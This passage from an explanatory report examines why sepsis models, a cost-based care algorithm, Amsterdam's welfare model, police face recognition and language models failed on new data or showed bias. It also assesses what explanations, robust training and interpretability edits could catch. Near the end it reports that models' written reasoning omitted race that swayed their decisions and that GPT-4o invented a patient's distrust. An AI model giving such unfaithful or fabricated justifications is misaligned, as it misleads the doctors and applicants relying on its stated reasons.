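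The new model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold copied from one hospital could fail badly at another. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

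In August 2025, three years after the new model's release, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old one, so their patients were not benefiting from the repair.

A model can also help patients while being less accurate than advertised. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) studied a sepsis model for children that did worse in two emergency departments than its vendor had reported. After the hospitals introduced it, children with sepsis got intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. The death rate fell from 6.1% (45 of 741 children) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could be due to chance. Other changes in care over the same years could explain the faster treatment.

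### Why one sepsis model travelled and another did not

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a neural network trained on US intensive care records. Its AUROC was 0.84 on other US records but 0.67 on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. No hospital had used the model on patients, so the drop shows a risk of deployment rather than actual harm to patients.

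One possible cause resembles the scanner mark. The network's input showed which measurements were missing from a patient's record. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so a missing test can be a sign that a patient is doing well. But hospitals have different testing habits, so a missing test may mean something else in Berlin. An explanation that ranked missing tests among the most important features could have prompted the developers to remove those features and test the model again.

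The definition of sepsis also changed. The Berlin records had no laboratory cultures, so the researchers inferred an infection when a patient took antibiotics for at least three days. Some of the drop may therefore come from the labels. The scoring method also affected the Berlin result, which fell from 0.67 to 0.61 when the researchers scored one prediction per patient, made six hours before sepsis began, instead of every hourly prediction.

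Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, did much better outside the health system where it was developed. Its developers had warned in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that their experience at one hospital might not apply elsewhere. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) later reported AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, based on 205,005 emergency department visits at another health system, Summa Health.

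Readability cannot explain the difference, because both models are neural networks. The patients probably explain part of it. Many people in an emergency department have minor injuries, and a model can easily rank them below someone with sepsis. Suppose a model ranks a sepsis patient above a person with a minor problem 98% of the time, but above another seriously ill person only 65% of the time. If 80% of the patients without sepsis have minor problems, its AUROC is

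0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.65 ≈ 0.91

The same model has an AUROC of 0.65 in an intensive care unit where everyone is seriously ill, even though it is no worse at judging any kind of patient.

Wong and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Epic's second model scored 0.90 and 0.92 at the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and 0.82 and 0.85 at the other two. Sepsis Watch could also raise false alarms despite its high AUROC. Its area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of alerts that are correct as the threshold varies, was only 0.177 to 0.252.

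These studies did not run both models on the same patients, so they cannot show how much of Sepsis Watch's success came from the model and how much from the setting. A hospital choosing between the two could not tell which model is better by comparing their published scores.

### Cost in place of illness

The American health care algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness had a different problem, because it predicted cost well. A hospital used its scores to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm did not use race, and *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same medical costs.

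At the score where the hospital automatically picked patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that selecting equally ill patients at the same rate would have raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The scoring harmed the sick patients who missed out on the extra help.

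An example shows why the tools would have struggled. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. Care for one will cost $10,000 next year, and care for the other will cost $7,000 because she has trouble getting to appointments. A model predicts both figures exactly, and the programme accepts anyone above $8,000.

- **Accuracy.** The model makes no errors, so neither internal nor external validation finds a fault.
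- **Explanation.** SHAP correctly reports that the second patient's score is low because she had fewer visits and lower past costs. This looks reasonable to anyone who thinks of the score as a prediction of cost.
- **Robust training.** GroupDRO has no worst-off group to help, because the loss is zero for everyone.

A patient who needs care but has had little spent on them does not get help. Obermeyer and colleagues found this fault by comparing patients' scores with their number of chronic conditions. An explanation of the scores could have prompted that comparison, but only for a reader who already suspected that spending and need were different.

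The researchers worked with the algorithm's developer to change its target to a combination of cost and health, and the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%. Developers could make this repair without replacing the algorithm or reforming the health system, although someone first had to ask what the score was for. This suggests that such faults can sometimes be fixed by technical means.

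### Amsterdam's fair welfare model

Amsterdam followed much of the advice from supporters of explainable and fair AI. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model's code and worked with the city to analyse its results.

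Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city consulted outside experts and a council that included welfare recipients. The council objected that the experiment threatened people's rights and asked the city to stop.

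The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then tried it on more recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It was biased against people from abroad. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
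| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the second measure and to Dutch applicants on the third. The city chose to equalize the second measure between the two groups because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To do this, it reweighted the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the opposite among the rest. In testing, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. *Researchworthiness*, an official entry on Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, publicly stated that the model was better than staff at picking applications to investigate and treated people more equally on almost all sensitive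 characteristics.

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements or visit their homes. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants.

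A label shift probably explains the extra flags. More than half of the applications in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Suppose the true shares deserving investigation were 50% in the training data and 7% among applicants, and the scores were accurate for the training data. The formula that corrects a court's risk scores for local crime rates then converts the city's cut-off score of 0.56 into a real chance of about 9% that an application deserved investigation. To flag only people with a real chance of at least 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

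A higher cut-off would not explain why the bias reversed. Chance may have played a part, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 11% of women and 9% of men, a gap that large would arise about one time in five even if the model treated both groups equally. If it wrongly flagged 33% of women and 27% of men, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

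The labels were also weak. The city admitted that deciding whether an application deserved investigation was partly subjective, so the model learned from caseworkers' judgments, and other employees judged whether its flags were right. The city's tests had found that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

A readable model did not prevent any of this. Its curves showed anyone how each feature affected a score, but not how often the model would later wrongly flag women. The city found the bias by counting errors in each group, first in testing and then in the pilot. As with the X-ray models whose fairness changed between hospitals, the repair worked on the developers' data but failed on new data.

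Supporters of local testing can fairly count the pilot as a success, because it exposed the problem before the city had used the model on many people. But the city then went back to its caseworkers without correcting the bias it had found in their decisions. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the city had chosen the wrong task and suggested looking instead for people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

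### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs. The software returns the most similar faces, which officers are supposed to treat as leads. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that most algorithms have shown bias in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but that the top-ranked ones now show very small differences between groups.

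Even a very accurate face recognition system will often match innocent people when it searches a large database. If it wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of 10 million faces will return ten innocent people on average. Every match will be wrong if the culprit is not in the database.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the people arrested, had counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026 (ACLU, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). The total is probably a little higher, because its April list of names left out at least two cases that journalists have reported, one in Miami and one in Kentucky. Most of the people arrested were Black.

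Robert Dillon, a Florida man, lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where someone had tried to lure a child. Police got a warrant using a possible match from grainy security footage and a witness who picked his photograph from a line-up. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describe Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, although she was in Oklahoma when it happened. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, but the suspect in the footage was not visibly pregnant.

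A line-up does not provide independent evidence if the software chose the suspect for looking like the culprit. Suppose police think there is a 50% chance that their suspect is guilty, and a witness picks out a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If an innocent suspect would have no special resemblance to the culprit, a witness might pick him from six photographs one time in six. Being picked then raises the chance of guilt to 83%. If an innocent suspect would closely resemble the culprit, a witness might pick him 60% of the time, and being picked raises the chance of guilt only to 57%. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a false match tainted a line-up.

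An explanation of the match would probably not have helped, because the software had done its task of finding similar faces. A heatmap over the eyes and jaw would have shown officers that the two faces were alike, which they could already see, and might have made them more confident. Robust training could reduce false matches for the groups most affected by them. But these arrests happened because officers relied too heavily on the match. They had evidence against it, or could easily have found it, and went ahead anyway.

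Written warnings have not been enough to stop wrongful arrests based on face recognition. A *Washington Post* investigation, recorded in the AI Incident Database, found that police had arrested people on matches without independent evidence, in most cases against their own rules, and that in one report police called an unchecked result a "100% match". In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongful-arrest suit against a detective proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the lawsuit, the detective's department already had a policy against relying on a match alone.

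Detroit adopted stricter rules for facial recognition after three wrongful arrests and a lawsuit. Under a 2024 settlement, its officers may no longer seek a warrant based only on a match and a line-up. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, when police made 100. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, but with so few, it would take years to learn whether each search is now less likely to lead to one.

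### Where each case broke

These cases are not a random sample of AI systems, so nobody can use them to estimate how often the tools fail. Suppose 100 models have serious faults, and explanations or robust training help developers fix 60 of them before release. If outsiders later discover five of the remaining 40, every publicly known failure will be one the tools missed, even though the tools caught most of the faults.

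Many failures also stay hidden. Patients who never hear about a care programme don't know to complain, and unlike an arrest, their omission leaves no court record. Even some people who were arrested did not know that face recognition had played a part, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 815*. Amsterdam handed over its records at once, but Lighthouse Reports fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere, so the best-documented cases may come from unusually open organizations. Patel and colleagues suspect that researchers are less likely to publish poor results for hospital models, which would make the published average look too good.

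The table shows where each case went wrong. The entries on what the tools could have done are inferences, because nobody has rerun these cases with different tools.

| Case | What broke | Could an explanation have helped? | Could robust training have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | The target was wrong, and many hospitals did not act | Probably, by showing that the model used antibiotics | Not with the same labels |
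| Sepsis model tested in Berlin, never deployed | Performance did not hold in a new place, and the definition of sepsis changed | Perhaps, by showing that the model used missing tests | Perhaps, with data from hospitals that test differently |
| Sepsis Watch at Summa Health | Nothing in the ranking of patients, though false alarms were likely | No fault to find in the ranking | No clear need |
| Care allocation | The target was cost instead of illness | Only for a reader who doubted the target | No |
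| Smart Check | The repair did not hold on new applications, and the labels were subjective | No, the model was already readable | The city's reweighting worked in testing but failed in the pilot |
| Face recognition | Police did not check the matches | Probably not | Partly, by reducing false matches for some groups |

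## Do language models and tools that read their internals change the picture?

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers that learned one task from one kind of data. A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous range of human writing, and it can answer questions on almost any subject and give reasons in words. Its broad training could shrink the deployment gap because fewer cases should be unfamiliar to it, and its stated reasons might help by exposing a bad rule that a heatmap would miss. Researchers can also find some concepts in a language model's internal numbers and edit them directly.

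### Accurate alone, much less useful with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

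| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant listed one at the end | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model. If a third of the people using a model named one, about 47% of the control group did. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while the people using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

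The table shows two separate losses. About 26 percentage points were lost because the model did not get the information it needed or misread it. In 16 of 30 conversations the team read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and those details came up later in only seven of the 16. At least 34 more points were lost because participants left a relevant condition out of their answer after the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. The participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

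The models were partly at fault. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

This was hard to predict from standard tests. For some scenarios, the models scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using them answered correctly. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with those of the participants. A developer who relied on either test would have overestimated how much the models helped.

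The participants were imagining an illness, and people who are really in pain may describe their symptoms better or worse. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version.

### Do newer systems do better?

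Asking questions does seem to help. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was 27.6% higher on average. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot followed the standard questions that doctors learn or chose its own.

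The study also gives an example of a system whose accuracy carried over fairly well to a different population. The chatbot's top five diagnoses included the health professional's diagnosis for 77.7% of the app users who reported one. In a separate panel of 1,509 people from the general US population, who had a very different mix of illnesses, the figure was 72.6%. The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors could not ask their own questions.

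Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the UK trial largely to incomplete or misleading information from users. The trial's figures suggest that this explains less than half of the poor results, because most of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. *SymptomAI* scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it, so it measured progress only on the loss that occurs before the model mentions a relevant condition.

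Other recent evidence is mixed. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital where physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, but they stepped in during up to six conversations to correct the chatbot or add something it had left out. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it for 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. That test used written cases, so users' mistakes cannot explain the errors.

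None of these studies compares what people decide with and without a newer model, the comparison that revealed the problem in the UK trial. A better model might not fix the problem, because people can misjudge its suggestions in either direction. Participants in the UK trial ignored many correct suggestions, while the doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* accepted wrong ones. Those 46 doctors made 736 pairs of decisions, and their invitation had not told them that some of the model's answers would be incorrect.

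### Bias after safety training

Developers use safety training, in which people's ratings steer a model away from harmful answers, to suppress open prejudice. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, looked for subtler bias in ten models from mid-2025. They made each model assign words such as "reliable" or "non-compliant" to one of two groups of people, and scored the result like this:

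bias = share of favourable words given to the favoured group + share of unfavourable words given to the other group − 1

A score of 0 means no pattern and 1 means a complete stereotype. A model that gives four of five favourable words to white patients and four of five unfavourable words to Black patients scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The average score was 0.38 overall and 0.61 for race. In a second task, models wrote short profiles of two patients, one white and one Black, and then decided which was more likely to follow medical advice. Across all tasks of this type, 66.4% of decisions matched the stereotype, compared with 50% by chance.

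These results show that models can have strong stereotyped associations after safety training. Jia and colleagues did not test the same models without that training, so the results don't measure how much it helped. The tasks also forced models to choose between two groups, which a doctor would rarely ask them to do.

The link between associations and decisions is also unclear. According to the paper's abstract, stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the odds ratios in its results are below 1, which means the opposite. Jia and colleagues suggest that obvious stereotypes trigger the safety training while subtler ones get past it, but a mistake in how they coded the answers could produce the same pattern. For health insurance, where the association was at the top of the scale, GPT-4o's decisions leaned slightly against the stereotype.

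Experiments that change only a patient's description are easier to interpret. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 patient descriptions and gave them to ten model configurations. Half described clear cases of anorexia, and the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. The other half were ambiguous, and the diagnosis in those cases depended heavily on race and gender. The odds of a depression diagnosis were six times as high for Black patients as for white patients with the same symptoms. At that ratio, a model that diagnosed depression in 30% of the white patients would diagnose it in about 72% of the Black patients.

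An ambiguous case has no single right answer, so the study shows that the models treated groups unequally, but not which group got the wrong diagnosis. A developer who tested the models for fairness only on clear cases would have found no bias, but patients often have unclear symptoms.

### Teams of models that agree on a biased answer

Some developers combine several copies of a language model into a team, hoping that discussion will correct individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested this with 120 real emergency cases. They gave a team of five copies of one model the same case with different words for the patient's race. The copies answered separately, then read some of each other's answers over two rounds. A final step combined their views into a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers tested five models and four patterns of communication,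 such as a chain or a ring, and ran each combination three times.

In 57 of the 60 runs, the team rated the Black version of the patients as more urgent on average than the white version, and in the other three it rated them the same. The effect was consistent but small. The average gap for each combination was between 0.019 and 0.069 of a triage level, equivalent to moving about two to eight of the 120 patients up one level. All 60 runs used the same patients, so they are not independent confirmations.

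Wang and colleagues describe how discussion can hide such a gap. In one case, three of the five agents rated the Black version one level more urgent than the white version. The other two initially gave both versions the same rating but joined the majority after one round of discussion. The final decision was unanimous, and someone reading either record alone would have seen nothing wrong.

The paper also argues, on weaker evidence, that every model has some pattern of communication that amplifies the bias. In 13 of the 20 combinations, the team's gap was at least as large as the gap in the agents' first answers, but one of those increases amounts to a single decision out of 360. The experiment does show that discussion did not remove the bias.

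Measuring accuracy would not have revealed it either, because the models' errors, judged against the triage levels hospital staff had recorded, were about equally large for both versions of the patients. Giving Black patients more urgent care can cause harm, even if it seems fair given how often other systems have underserved them. Emergency departments have limited staff, so moving one patient up makes others wait, and unnecessary tests carry risks.

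The direction of the bias also differs between studies. The models in *Disparity Laundering* favoured Black patients, while those in Jia and colleagues' word tests favoured white ones. A developer who corrected a model based on one test could therefore make it more biased on another task.

### Instructions that stop working in realistic settings

Telling a language model to be fair is the easiest remedy, and it works in simple tests. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to be impartial lowered GPT-4o's bias score by an average of 0.262. On one race task, a similar instruction cut another model's score from 0.945 to 0.048.

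Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this success did not carry over to more realistic prompts. They asked models whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender, such as names. With any of four instructions against bias, the models showed almost none. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions in place, the gap in interview rates for one model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of Black applicants.

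GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates. The bias favoured Black and female applicants throughout. The gap remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted the company's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

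This is a deployment gap in fairness. A few sentences of ordinary business text undid a fix that had passed its tests, even though the applicants and the model had not changed.

Instructions did no better in the emergency cases. *Disparity Laundering* compares several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on the triage gap |
|---|---|
| Tell the final step to be fair | Changed it by about 0.02 of a level at most, in either direction |
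| Delete race from what the final step reads | The same |
| Ask every agent to correct its own bias | Increased it in 17 of 20 combinations |
| Leave race out of the case from the start | Removed it |

Deleting race at the final step was too late because the agents had already used it in setting triage levels and ordering tests. Leaving race out from the start worked by design, because it made the two versions of the case identical, and it barely affected accuracy.

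Wang and colleagues prefer a different remedy, in which each of the five agents sees the patient described with a different race or with no race stated. They report that this cut the gap by 67% to 94% when all the agents could read each other's answers. The gap measures how much the agents still disagreed at the end of the discussion, so it would shrink whenever they converged, even on an unfair answer. The better argument for the remedy is that the team always sees the same set of versions, so its decision cannot depend on the patient's stated race.

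Leaving out a word does not help if other details reveal the same information. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some models then favoured applicants from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Developers may have to change what happens inside the model to deal with clues like these.

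### How the internal tools work

Each layer of a language model turns every word or part of a word in the text into a long list of numbers, called its activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in these numbers, so that moving the activations along it makes the concept stronger or weaker.

A linear probe looks for one concept that the user has chosen. The user collects texts with and without the concept, records the activations h for each, and fits a weight for every number in the list:

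p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and training sets w and b to make these estimates as accurate as possible on the labelled texts. Probes are easy to train and need little compute. But as with the randomized language model, detecting race in a résumé with a probe does not show that the model uses race.

A sparse autoencoder does not need a concept chosen in advance. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

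f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first line turns the activations into features and sets negative values to zero. The second rebuilds the activations from those features. The loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations and, through λ, the total strength of the features. This second penalty pushes most features to zero. A researcher then reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and tries to name it. In principle, this could reveal an unsuspected shortcut, which was difficult with heatmaps in the experiments with planted hospital tags.

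Removing a direction goes a step further and changes the model's behaviour. Karvonen and Marks did it in four steps at each layer:

1. Average the activations for texts about one group, r₊, and for texts about the other, r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread σ, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u. Dividing by the spread stops a few naturally large numbers from dominating.
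3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. While the model reads a new résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the average value along the race direction is 4 for Black applicants and 2 for white applicants, so the midpoint is 3. If part of a résumé has a value of 3.8, the edit subtracts 0.8 along that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Every résumé ends up at 3, so later layers can no longer use that direction to distinguish the groups. They might still distinguish them if the network also stores race in a more complicated form.

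### One success and one failure

Karvonen and Marks learned the race and gender directions from short artificial texts, then tested the edit on real résumés with four models whose internals are public. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when only a college hinted at the applicant's race, even though the researchers had found the direction without using colleges. This suggests the model was responding to race and not just to the college's prestige.

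As a side effect, the edit modestly lowered accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models and by 3.7 points for the fourth. Setting the direction to zero instead of the midpoint had damaged some models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers.

As in the chest X-ray study, fairness carried over to new data better when the model's internal numbers held less information about people's groups. The X-ray models that held the least such information tended to stay fairest at new hospitals. However, Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who removed race information from two smaller language models. This cut the bias by about half, but the reduction did not carry over well to differently worded prompts.

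An employer that rents a closed model over the internet also cannot make the edit, because only the developer can access the activations. Hiring is a favourable case for removing this information, since race and gender should not affect who gets an interview. Medical models sometimes need it, so a hospital would have to remove it for some questions and keep it for others.

Sparse autoencoders have had less practical success. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested whether they could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds absent from the training data. A simple linear probe on the raw activations did better than classifiers built from the autoencoder's features, and the team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. One likely reason is that an autoencoder never reconstructs the activations exactly, and the missing part may contain information the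 task needs.

The DeepMind test was somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the team already knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples. The main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they might find faults nobody has thought to label. But a hospital that wants to use them for this needs evidence that they find such faults in practice, and the DeepMind result does not provide it.

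*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) applies both sparse autoencoders and directions to medical conversations. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered orthopaedic questions with no assigned role, as a specialist in the right field, and as a specialist in the wrong one. The researchers recorded which features were active and how far the activations pointed towards each of 17 areas of medicine. A resident surgeon and a medical student then compared the answers without knowing which role had produced them, so the researchers could check the internal signals against human preferences. This is closer to practical use than naming features, but two raters and 41 cases can give only a first indication.

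### When a model gives its reasons

A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. In cases involving bias, this reasoning has been a poor guide to what affected the answer, even though it looks like the explanation that doctors and job applicants have been asking for.

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning of three models in settings where the models' decisions were clearly biased. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length, and found 63 résumés for which its decision changed when the signs of race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned either as a factor. In Wang and colleagues' study of teams of agents, the final triage level differed between the Black and white versions of a patient in 62 of 720 pairs of runs, and none of the 1,983 rationales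 behind those decisions mentioned race.

Some of these changes must have been due to chance, because language models can give different answers to the same question. When Mistral agents answered separately, they rated the Black version more urgent 127 times and the white version more urgent 26 times. If chance is equally likely to work in either direction, it could explain about 52 of those 153 changes, about 26 in each direction, leaving about 100 that need another explanation. An accurate rationale for the changes due to chance would not mention race.

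Written reasoning does sometimes reveal a bias. Jia and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Reasoner justified some decisions by stating that a group of patients had historically been less likely to follow medical advice. A doctor who read that sentence could object to it. In another case, GPT-4o justified a decision by writing that a Black patient had "expressed distrust", although the prompt had given no information about the patient's behaviour. A doctor would need to check the original record to notice that GPT-4o had invented this detail.

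Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's written reasoning may be more faithful when the model needs the intermediate steps to reach its answer, as in a hard mathematics problem. A model can judge a résumé without such steps and then produce a plausible justification for either decision. Written reasons may therefore be least reliable in some of the tasks where people most want them, such as triage and hiring.

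Changing the input is a more direct check, as it was with the scanner mark. A hospital can give a system the same case several times with different words for the patient's race and compare the average decisions, as in the triage experiment. This test works without access to the model's activations and can cover a whole team of agents at once. However, it has to use the prompts and ambiguous cases that the system will meet in real use, since simpler tests missed the bias in both the hiring and the eating disorder experiments.
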